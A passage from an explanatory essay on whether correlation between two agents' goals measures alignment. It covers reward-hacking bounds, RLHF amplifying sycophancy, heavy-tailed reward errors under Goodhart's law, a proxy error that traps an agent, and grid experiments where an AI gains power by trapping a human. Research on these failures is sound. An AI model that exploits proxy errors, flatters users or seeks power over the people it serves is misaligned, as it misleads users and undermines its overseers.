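| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

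Max-min has the better worst case in every environment, often by a huge margin, but it earned more true reward in only two of the five. The possible loss of five million standard deviations arises because ORPO's policy visits some pairs far more often than the base policy does, and the correlation allows the true reward to be almost anything on those pairs.

Every worst-case figure is below zero, so neither method guaranteed an improvement over the base policy, but nine of the ten policies did improve on it. The bound was far too pessimistic for these rewards, though perhaps not for others. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, Liu and colleagues also scored the policies on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. Max-min had the highest average reward over a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence for it than the worst case alone.

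Part of ORPO's poor worst case came from measurement error. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each pair than the base policy does, and ORPO's original version hardly trained this network. Training it properly improved ORPO's worst case in glucose monitoring from −27.5 to −8.8.

Max-min was also sensitive to the value of r chosen for training. In the traffic simulation, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Max-min beat the base policy at 0.3 and 0.4 and did worse at the other seven. ORPO, with penalties matched to the same nine values, did worse than the base policy at only two. Guessing r wrongly could therefore lead to reward hacking even with a method designed to prevent it.

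### Where the base policy never goes

Both bounds assume that the new policy visits only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. If it visits any other pair, p(x) is zero for that pair and C is infinite. The true reward for that pair could be anything, since a pair with zero weight has no effect on the correlation. The Mirage reward function in the maze showed that even a very small weight can be dangerous.

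The assumption also excludes some good changes. If the only way to improve on the base policy is to do something it never does, the bounds can't show that the change is safe.

In the traffic simulation, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in pairs that the base policy apparently never visited, while max-min's spent none. Liu and colleagues left the affected trajectories out of the worst-case figures. Even that small share would lower ORPO's overall reward by nearly four standard deviations if the true reward in those pairs were 10,000 standard deviations below average. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the researchers found no such pairs for any policy, but they acknowledge that their neural network may have missed some.

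### When behaviour hardly varies

The correlation is undefined if the base policy stays in one state and always does the same thing there, like the robot that never leaves square 1. Watching this robot would not reveal how much the two agents agree.

A deterministic policy, one that always does the same thing in the same state, can still produce a correlation if it moves between states. Suppose the robot walks from square 1 to square 3 and stays there. One agent gets a reward of 1 on square 3, the other gets 1 on square 1, and all other rewards are zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correlation is −0.69. With a factor of 0.99, it is −0.71, even though the robot spends 98 per cent of its discounted time on square 3 and all the variation in rewards comes from its first two steps.

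Adding a little randomness makes the correlation defined but not necessarily informative. Suppose a robot that normally stays on square 1 sometimes slips onto square 2, and rewards depend only on the square. There are then only two points to correlate, so the correlation is 1 or −1 unless one of the agents is indifferent between the squares. It doesn't reflect how either agent values square 3. A base policy needs to cover a reasonable variety of situations, and Liu and colleagues note that this is hard to ensure in practice.

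### Choosing the base policy

The choice of base policy, the behaviour that counts as ordinary, affects both the correlation and the standard for judging the result, as the two switches to D showed. A worse base policy is easier to beat, so almost any optimization looks harmless by comparison.

A guarantee is also less useful when the base policy is poor, because a new policy can match it and still be poor. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is close to the best possible, a policy that their bound certifies as no worse will be too.

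Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested weaker base policies in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. In the tomato environment, for instance, the base policy had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. They compared staying close to the base policy with a method that corrects the proxy. This method collects preferences between runs of the optimized policy and runs of the base policy, and uses them to learn where the proxy is wrong.

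Correcting the proxy worked better than staying close to the base policy. The answers were simulated from the true reward, so real people might give less useful ones. The method also matched or beat the alternatives when the base policy was a randomly initialized network. Such a policy would be a poor model to imitate, but comparing it with the optimized policy still helped reveal the proxy's mistakes.

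## What optimization does to the weights

As an agent gets better at pursuing its goal, it brings about some outcomes more often and others less often, which changes the weights. A correlation between two agents' goals measured beforehand may therefore become inaccurate partway through optimization. A simple model in which only one agent optimizes shows exactly when this happens.

### Multiplying the weights

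Let U be the utility of the agent that optimizes and V the utility of the other agent. The default distribution p₀ gives the weights before optimization. Optimizing multiplies each outcome's weight by exp(k·U) and rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1:

p_k(x) = p₀(x)·exp(k·U(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(x)·exp(k·U(x))

The number k is the optimization pressure. At k = 0 the weights are unchanged, and as k grows, the weight concentrates on the outcomes that the first agent likes best.

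These weights are also the best an agent can do if it pays a penalty for departing from the default. Suppose it may choose any distribution q, and it maximizes its average utility minus 1/k times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p₀. Writing out the definitions gives

k·E_q[U] − KL(q‖p₀) = log Z − KL(q‖p_k)

The left side is k times what the agent maximizes. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and is positive otherwise, so the best choice is q = p_k. Developers use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly.

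### The covariance identity

Differentiating log p_k(x) with respect to k gives U(x) − E_k[U], where E_k is the average under the current weights. An outcome therefore gains weight if its U is above the current average and loses weight if it is below. Multiplying each change in weight by V and adding up gives the rate at which the other agent's average utility changes:

dE_k[V]/dk = Σ p_k(x)·(U(x) − E_k[U])·V(x) = Cov_k(U, V)

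The total change in V up to a pressure K is the integral of these covariances from k = 0 to k = K. So with a single optimizer, we can predict the first small change in V from the default distribution, and each later change from the distribution reached by that point.

Replacing V with U shows that the first agent's average rises at the rate Var_k(U). For each unit the first agent gains, the second gains Cov_k(U, V)/Var_k(U), which is the current correlation multiplied by the ratio of V's standard deviation to U's.

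### The six outcomes under pressure

The table applies this to the six-outcome example, starting from equal weights.

| k | Weight on D | Average U | Average V | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 4.50 | 4.50 | 11.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 5.89 | 5.54 | 9.07 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 7.10 | 6.26 | 5.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 49% | 7.99 | 6.63 | 2.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.42 | 59% | 8.67 | 6.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
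| 0.5 | 65% | 8.97 | 6.72 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 87% | 9.70 | 6.30 | −0.62 | −0.94 |
| 2 | 98% | 9.96 | 6.04 | −0.08 | −1.00 |

Initially, the first agent mostly moves weight away from A, B and C, which benefits both agents. By k = 0.42, those three outcomes together have only 4 per cent of the weight. After that, the first agent gains mainly by moving weight from E and F to D, and V falls towards 6.

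Extending the first step in a straight line would predict an average V of 9.2 at k = 0.42, but the actual average is 6.75. The early correlation still gives the right overall direction, because the second agent ends up with 6 instead of 4.5. But if the first agent was already fairly competent, and the default was the distribution at k = 0.42, every further step makes the second agent worse off.

The last row shows why covariance matters as well as correlation. The agents' goals look perfectly opposed at k = 2, but the second agent can lose only 0.04 more because the outcome is already almost always D.

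### Predicting the later steps from the default

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the total change that uses only the default weights:

E_k[V] − E₀[V] = Cov₀(V, exp(k·U)) / Z

So the answer for large k can be calculated from the default distribution by correlating V with exp(k·U) instead of U. In the six-outcome example, that correlation is 0.81 for very small k and 0.18 for very large k. It stays positive, which agrees with V ending above 4.5. The correlation is hard to estimate in practice because, when k is large, exp(k·U) depends mostly on a few top outcomes, and a sample of ordinary behaviour may contain none of them.

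Shapira and colleagues used the formula to study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. U is the reward model's score, and V is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the mistake. Under weak pressure, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make sycophancy grow even if agreeing answers have a lower average score.

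To test the prediction, the researchers took a set of questions that each contained a mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

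This is good evidence that a default covariance can predict the direction of change, especially since a different model wrote the answers used to measure the covariance. But this tests only the direction, and the researchers told that model which answers should agree. If a model would almost never agree without being told to, V hardly varies and the covariance is close to zero, so there is little sycophancy to amplify.

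### When the early correlation lasts

If U and V are jointly normal, multiplying the weights by exp(k·U) shifts the average of U by k·Var(U) and the average of V by k·Cov(U, V). The variances and the covariance don't change, so a correlation measured at the start still applies however strong the optimization.

Other kinds of optimization can lower the correlation without harm. Suppose U and V are normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the agent accepts only outcomes where U is above a threshold. The correlation among accepted outcomes is 0.41 if the threshold is two standard deviations above average, and 0.28 if it is four. Yet the average of V rises from 0 to 1.9 standard deviations with the first threshold and to 3.4 with the second. The correlation falls because the threshold restricts the range of U, as university admissions restricted the range of test scores.

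Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that, for normal variables, the correlation above the threshold falls towards zero roughly in inverse proportion to the threshold, even while the goal keeps improving. A falling correlation among the top scorers is therefore, by itself, a poor sign that the goal is getting worse.

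### Why the top scorers differ

The essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015) describes the same pattern in everyday measures. For example, the tennis players with the fastest serves are good, but they aren't the very best players.

*Why the tails come apart* explains this with a model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. The very few people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence are probably about average in conscientiousness. Many more people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, so some of them are likely to be exceptionally conscientious too, and those people end up richer than the most intelligent. One reader's simulations suggested that the top scorer on one measure is usually also the top scorer on the other only when the correlation exceeds about 0.95.

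The second agent loses something from this divergence even when the early correlation lasts. If the correlation is 0.8 and the first agent picks its favourite of 1,000 outcomes, the second agent can expect an outcome 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for its own favourite. With a million outcomes, the figures are 3.9 and 4.9. The second agent does better with more outcomes to choose from, so there is no conflict in the sense used here, but its regret grows from about 0.65 to 0.97.

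### Errors with heavy tails

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution but more common in a heavy-tailed one, where the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Many financial returns are heavy-tailed. If U is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every positive k, so the reweighted distribution doesn't exist.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what a KL penalty can guarantee. They write the optimized reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the default policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average U with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the default. If V is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than its average under the default policy. These results don't require X and V to be independent.

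The proof moves a tiny amount of weight to extremely high values of U. Suppose the chance that U exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. To raise the average by 10, a policy can produce values above 1,000 about 0.67 per cent of the time, instead of once in a billion. This requires a KL divergence of only 0.10, or 0.0002 if the policy uses values above a million instead. If U were normal with the same variance, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of 67. The average of V hardly changes, because behaviour is the same as before more than 99 per cent of the time.

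The paper's positive result needs stronger conditions. If X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the average of V grow without limit. The reason comes from the covariance identity. The factor exp(k·U) is the product of exp(k·X) and exp(k·V), so X and V stay independent at every step. The covariance of U and V is then the variance of V, which is positive.

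Kwa and colleagues prove two similar results for an agent that accepts only outcomes with U above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average of V returns to its default value if X is independent of V, X is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. The average of V instead grows without limit if X is independent of V and the tail of X falls faster than any exponential.

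Light tails alone do not ensure that V keeps improving as the threshold on U rises. In a counterexample from the paper, V is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The default correlation is 0.52, but nearly all very high values of U come from large errors on mediocre outcomes. As the threshold rises, the average of V approaches 1, because outcomes with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as 0, but V stops improving in either case.

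### How likely are heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model. A search for texts with unusually high scores found none that a policy could use to raise its average score much at a low KL divergence. Producing the best text found 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both reward models are now old.

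Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that optimizing a reward model too far can make answers worse. Light-tailed scores don't explain this. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the reward model's errors depend on the true utility.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi later constructed an example of the strong form in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when the goal is low. As the threshold rises, the goal's average value falls to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

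Another response is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for making rare outcomes common. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average reward for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + C), where C is the chi-squared divergence. In the example with values above 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.10 but C is about 44,000, so a chi-squared penalty would have ruled out that policy.

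### When wrong answers have the wider spread

Optimization can also reduce accuracy when scores are normally distributed within each of two groups. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread, best-of-N selection first improves accuracy and then lowers it as N grows, because the very highest scores belong to wrong answers.

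Suppose the averages differ by 1, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Multiplying the weights by exp(k·U) multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(k − 0.625k²). The odds peak at k = 0.8, at 1.5 times their starting value, and return to that starting value at k = 1.6. A rough formula in the paper gives a turning point of about 7 answers for best-of-N. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.25, the turning point would be about 3,000 answers, so the problem would hardly ever appear in practice.

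The shape of the score distribution doesn't show which high scores are mistakes. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses that shape to decide how aggressively to select answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) also uses labels that show which answers were right. This is more informative, but someone has to supply the labels.

When a proxy is optimized, its mistakes about the best answers matter far more than its mistakes about the worst. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model in which the true quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a proxy reverses the order of either the best half or the worst half. Under the default weights, the proxy's correlation with true quality is 0.75 in both cases. Optimizing the proxy that reverses the best half raises average quality from 0.50 to about 0.63, then lowers it back to 0.50. Optimizing the one that reverses the worst half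 raises average quality all the way to 1. The correlation of true quality with exp(k·U), where U is the proxy's score, does differ between the two proxies when k is large.

Zhang and colleagues also trained language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. They refined some rubrics by asking a model what distinguished two good answers, and others by asking what distinguished two excellent ones. On medical questions, the trained model beat a reference model 22.4 per cent of the time with rubrics of the first kind and 26.5 per cent with the second. Using four varied pairs of excellent answers raised the win rate to 34.4 per cent. The model that wrote the rubrics also judged the answers, which may have raised these win rates, but scores on a separate medical benchmark rose too.

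### Reward models as teachers

Under the covariance identity, V improves at a rate equal to the correlation between U and V multiplied by both standard deviations. If U hardly varies across the outcomes the current policy produces, this rate is close to zero even when the correlation is high.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for policy gradient, the usual training method in RLHF. As the variance of the reward model's scores under the starting policy shrinks, the time needed to improve any reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of that variance. This holds however accurately the reward model ranks answers.

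The main experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a strong reward model as the "true" reward. Five weaker reward models were trained on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth ranked every answer correctly, but with only small differences in score. All scores are on a common scale, so their variances are comparable. Accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly.

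| Reward model | Variance under starting policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect ranker improved the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training data, the improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

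During the first couple of passes, training on some of the weaker reward models works better than training on the true reward. This advantage can disappear with longer training, because the true reward levels off sooner under the weaker models and may start to fall. Reward variance affects how fast the policy changes, and agreement with the true reward affects the direction of the change.

The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between language models. So a single ranking of reward models, computed on one fixed set of answers, can't be right for every language model.

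### A small error at one state

In problems that unfold over time, even the right policy's weights can give a misleading correlation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with a common state (reward 0), an instrumental state (reward −1) and a goal state (a large reward M). At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state. There it can stay or move to the goal state, from which it always returns to the common state.

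Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The best policy always moves and earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose a proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental state, where it gives M/20, or 5, instead of −1. Under the proxy, always moving earns 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental state earns 5. An agent that optimizes the proxy therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. A condition in Marklund and colleagues' appendix implies that this error has this effect whenever ε is below 1/19.

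The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.999 with equal weights on the three states, and 0.998 under the policy that always moves. It stays high even for an agent that stays at the instrumental state 99.9 per cent of the time it has the choice, at 0.85. (The worst-case bound does warn of the danger: starting from the best policy, it allows a loss of 0.20 standard deviations, which is exactly what happens.)

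The covariance identity still holds, but it applies to complete outcomes rather than visits to single states. An optimizer can't increase the weight on the goal state alone, because each visit to the goal leads to about a hundred steps in the common state. The three policies that matter are staying in the common state, staying in the instrumental state, and always moving. Their long-run average true rewards are 0, −1 and 0.97, and their average proxy rewards are 0, 5 and 1.03. The correlation between the true and proxy averages across these three policies is −0.76.

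Marklund and colleagues argue that errors like this arise naturally when reward models learn from human choices. People often prefer a situation because of what it will lead to, and a reward model can mistakenly treat the situation as rewarding in itself. They point to agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The learned reward was high near the top of a ladder on the way to a key, so an agent climbed the ladder and stayed there.

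## When both agents optimize

In the one-optimizer model, the second agent had no influence on the outcome. If both agents can influence it, they will at least agree to avoid outcomes that are bad for both. They will then disagree about all the remaining outcomes, even if their goals were highly correlated to begin with.

### What remains after the bad outcomes are gone

Suppose two agents discard every outcome that has an alternative better for one of them and at least as good for the other. The outcomes they keep make up the Pareto frontier. Take any two of these outcomes, X and Y. If the first agent prefers X to Y, the second must prefer Y to X, because otherwise they would have discarded Y. If the first agent is indifferent between them, the second must be too, for the same reason. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) uses this property as its definition, calling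 a proposal Pareto-optimal if, whenever one agent prefers an alternative, the other prefers the proposal.

The two agents therefore rank the distinct payoff pairs on the frontier in opposite orders, whatever their correlation over the full set. Kendall's and Spearman's correlations on the frontier are −1 under any weights. The Pearson correlation is always negative, but it is −1 only if the points lie on a straight line, as D, E and F do. If E were worth 9 to both agents instead of 8, the Pearson correlation over those three points would be −0.85.

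The frontier is usually a small part of the list. Suppose two agents rank 1,000 outcomes independently. The outcome in place k on the first agent's list, counting from its favourite, is on the frontier only if the second agent prefers it to all those above it, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of outcomes on the frontier is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. The agents' preferences are unrelated over all 1,000 outcomes but directly opposed over the few on the frontier.

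The exception is when both agents can get their favourite outcome at once. In the (3, 3) game, the correlation over the four cells was −0.25, but the frontier is the single cell (3, 3), so the agents don't disagree about which frontier outcome to choose.

Agents who each do the best they can for themselves don't always reach the frontier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating. *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises* (Kersten and Noronha, 1998) cites several studies in which most two-party negotiations ended in a compromise that both sides could have improved on. A correlation over the frontier leaves out these improvements that both agents would prefer, so it describes only the disagreement that would remain if they cooperated perfectly.

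### Both agents pushing at once

The model of optimization pressure extends easily to two agents with equal influence. Each outcome's weight is now multiplied by exp(k·U) for the first agent and exp(k·V) for the second, so by exp(k·(U + V)) overall. In the six-outcome example, starting from equal weights, this gives:

| k | Weight on A, B and C | Average utility of each agent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
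| 0 | 50% | 4.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 6.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 7.59 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.89 | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 7.99 | −0.96 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 8.00 | −1.00 |

The correlation falls from 0.81 to −1 while each agent's average utility rises from 4.5 to 8, never falling along the way. By the covariance identity, the second agent's average now rises at the rate Cov(U, V) + Var(V). The two variances are equal here, so this rate equals (1 + ρ)·Var(V), which stays positive until the correlation ρ reaches −1.

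Equal influence matters more to the second agent than the correlation does. If the first agent pushes even slightly harder, nearly all the weight eventually moves to D, and the second agent ends up with 6 instead of 8. The correlation can't predict this, because it doesn't depend on which agent is stronger. (Equal pressure also assumes that the two agents' utilities are on comparable scales.)

### How much is at stake

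If two outcomes give the agents utilities of (10, 9.99) and (9.99, 10), the correlation between their goals is −1, the same as for (10, 0) and (0, 10). An agent that accepts the other's preferred outcome loses only 0.01 in the first case but 10 in the second. Correlation divides by the spread of each agent's utilities, so it doesn't measure how much either agent stands to lose.

One remedy is to report how much each agent loses when the other gets its way, though the amount depends on the baseline. The second agent values D, the first agent's favourite, at 1.5 more than a random draw from the six outcomes, 2 less than the compromise at E, and 4 less than its own favourite, F. People in a dispute often disagree about which comparison is right.

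A loss also needs a unit, since multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 makes every loss look 100 times larger. Dividing by the agent's range solves this, but the range depends on which outcomes are counted. The loss of 4 is 40 per cent of the second agent's range over all six outcomes and 100 per cent of its range over D, E and F. Similarly, a loss of 0.01 is the whole range if (10, 9.99) and (9.99, 10) are the only outcomes, but 0.1 per cent of it if the agents could also end up with nothing. The bad outcomes that distort a correlation are therefore needed to measure what is at stake, because a stake can only be called small in comparison with something off the frontier.

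### Two agents on a small grid

In 2022 Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, ran an early test of how goal correlation relates to competition, with help from Simon Suo. Two simulated agents, one standing for a human and one for an AI, move around a three-by-three grid. They can occupy the same square, so there are 81 joint states. Each agent's reward for each joint state is drawn at random between 0 and 1.

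The experiments correlate how well placed the agents are as well as what they want. The measure, called POWER, is the reward an agent can expect to collect after leaving a state, averaged over many randomly drawn goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the agent's total discounted reward from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and γ is the discount factor. The factor in front turns the total into an average between 0 and 1. A square from which the agent can reach many others usually has high POWER, because it is a good starting point for many different goals.

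When the two agents always had identical rewards, their POWERs had a correlation of 1 across the 81 states. The human's POWER was slightly higher when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.9206) than when they swapped places (0.9139), because the AI was better at pursuing their common goal.

When the rewards were independent, the POWER correlation was about −0.5. The human was now best placed when it stood in the centre and the AI stood in a corner. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Agents with unrelated goals still want opposite things as means to those goals, because each does better with more options and the human does worse when the AI has more.

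To find out how much agreement would cancel this, Harris mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise. β is the reward correlation, measured across draws of goals. The POWER correlation reached zero at a β of about 0.2. Mixing the cases this way makes each state's POWER a weighted average of its POWER under identical rewards (weight β) and under independent rewards (weight 1 − β). Another way of producing the same reward correlation could give a different threshold.

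The set-up also gives the AI a large advantage. The human learns first, while the AI moves at random. The human's policy is then frozen and the AI learns the best response to it, so the human never adapts to the AI. Harris chose this order to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do, and it also avoids having to choose among several possible equilibria. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, apparently because the AI could exploit the frozen policy almost perfectly. The −0.5 is therefore evidence about a dominant agent and a helpless one, and the figure might differ if both agents could adapt.

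Harris concludes that a correlation coefficient isn't a useful measure of alignment for any real application. Two agents' rewards could be highly correlated overall even if the AI's highest rewards coincide with the human's lowest, and an AI that optimized well would then bring the human into one of those states. The POWER correlation has a similar weakness because it gives all 81 states equal weight, including those the agents would quickly leave.

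Later experiments used a maze with 31 squares and 961 joint states. With independent rewards, the POWER correlation was again negative. Harris then added a rule that the agents could not share a square, which removed 31 joint states. The effect depended on how far ahead the agents planned. Short-sighted agents became less opposed, because both had fewer options when they were next to each other and so preferred to keep apart. Far-sighted agents became more opposed, because the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER was highest in exactly the states where it could do so.

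Changing the rules of movement or the planning horizon changed how much the agents competed, even though the correlation between their rewards was zero throughout. Harris describes the evidence as anecdotal, and it comes from two small grids.

### Opposed goals without contact

Two agents can want opposite things without interfering with each other. Suppose two people share a room with one thermostat. One wants 18 degrees and the other wants 24, and each loses the square of the distance from their preferred temperature. With equal weights on the seven whole degrees from 18 to 24, the correlation between their goals is −0.85. The best compromise is 21 degrees, where each loses 9.

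If the two people have separate rooms, each can set their own thermostat and lose nothing, though their tastes are as different as before. An outcome now includes the temperature of both rooms, so there are 49 possible outcomes, and with equal weights on all of them the correlation is zero. Only one payoff pair is left on the frontier, the one where both people are comfortable. A correlation of −0.85 would still correctly describe their tastes, but a reader would wrongly infer from it that they are in conflict.

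Farzulla analyses the same contrast for agents that learn to manage resources. In the shared version, every agent's action moves the same quantity. Each agent has a target for that quantity and loses more the further the quantity is from the target. When the targets differ, some loss is unavoidable, however well the agents cooperate. For equally weighted agents, this unavoidable loss equals the variance of their targets, which is 9 in the thermostat example. In the separate version, each agent moves its own copy of the quantity. An agent that learns independently then faces the same problem whatever the others want, so the correlation between their targets can't affect its expected performance.

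This last point follows from logic alone. Farzulla's companion experiments tested what happens when the agents do share. With a shared quantity, the agents came closer to their ideal rewards when their targets were more positively correlated. The estimated effect of correlation grew as the proportion of shared quantities rose through four levels. Physical competition may not fully explain this, because sharing also makes it harder for each agent to learn which results it caused. When the agents had separate copies and learned by a method that trains them on a joint reward, Farzulla detected no effect of correlation, though this does not show that there was none.

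The evidence on outright opposition was less consistent. In the original experiments, no difference between opposed and unrelated targets at the same reward scale was significant after correction for multiple tests. Many of the targets were negative, but the quantity could not fall below zero. Agents with targets of −1 and −8 would both do best at zero, so they had nothing to disagree about. When Farzulla moved the targets into the feasible range, opposed agents did worse than unrelated ones at both reward scales and with both learning methods.

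Agents in a larger group also can't all be perfect rivals of each other. If every pair among n agents has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), because otherwise the variance of the sum of their targets would be negative. Two agents can be perfect rivals because their limit is −1, but for four agents the limit is −1/3.

Farzulla had proposed a "friction" index equal to stakes × (1 + missing information)/(1 + correlation), but it failed. A model that estimated the effects separately predicted the results better, and missing information and correlation interacted in the opposite direction from the one the formula implies. To his credit, Farzulla reports this openly. But the paper is a single-author preprint in the working-paper series of the organization where he works, and he designed most of the controls after finding faults in earlier analyses. The experiments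 also varied the correlation between targets and didn't measure the correlation between complete reward functions. They are better read as support for the general point about contact than as a measurement of how much it matters.

Separate copies can still be linked in less visible ways. If one boiler heats both rooms and can't keep both warm, the agents will be in dispute over the boiler instead of the thermostat. Farzulla makes the same point about agents that have separate resources but share a budget.

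### What the other agent could have done

Another approach is to ask how well one agent treats the other compared with how it could have treated it. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, proposed a ratio that does this. Fix what the first agent does, and look at everything the second could do in response. The ratio is

(first agent's expected utility − the worst the second could cause) / (the best the second could cause − the worst it could cause)

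It is 1 if the second agent does the best it can for the first and 0 if it does the worst.

In the (3, 3) game, the first player chooses top and the second chooses left, so the first player gets 3. It would have got 2 if the second player had chosen right, so the ratio is 1. If an accident leaves the first player able to choose only bottom, the second player still chooses left. The first player then gets −4 instead of the 0 it would have got from right, so the ratio is 0. The correlation over the four cells is −0.25 in both situations.

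The formula doesn't include the second agent's own utility, so the ratio describes that agent's action but not its motives. A player in a zero-sum game could score 1 by losing on purpose. To connect the ratio with goals, Kosoy suggests assuming that the second agent plays its best response, or that the two agents are at an equilibrium. Assuming an equilibrium can leave the ratio undefined. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time, so the second player can't change the first player's average payoff, and the ratio is 0/0. To avoid this, Kosoy lets the second player choose after seeing the first player's strategy.

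One objection is that people who call two agents aligned usually mean that they would treat each other well in a wide range of situations, but the ratio covers only one. Extending the ratio to more situations requires choosing which to include and how much weight to give each, which brings back the problem of the reference distribution.

The ratio also depends on which actions are available. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because the second player defects and leaves the first with 1, when cooperating would have given the first 5. If the second player also had an option that would leave the first with −95, and would never use it, the ratio would rise to (1 + 95)/(5 + 95), or 0.96. The second player would still defect, but it would look almost perfectly considerate because it avoided the far worse option. Similarly, including an outcome that is disastrous for both agents can make rivals'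 goals look aligned.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study people who each hand a decision to a machine. They ask how much the people lose if the machines have the wrong goals, make mistakes or fail to cooperate. In one of their examples, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, minus 3 or 2 respectively if both choose the same road and cause congestion:

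| | Motorway | Beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they split up, the average is 4. If both could get their favourite results at once, the average would be 6. Sourbut and colleagues call 4 the maximal welfare and 6 the ideal welfare.

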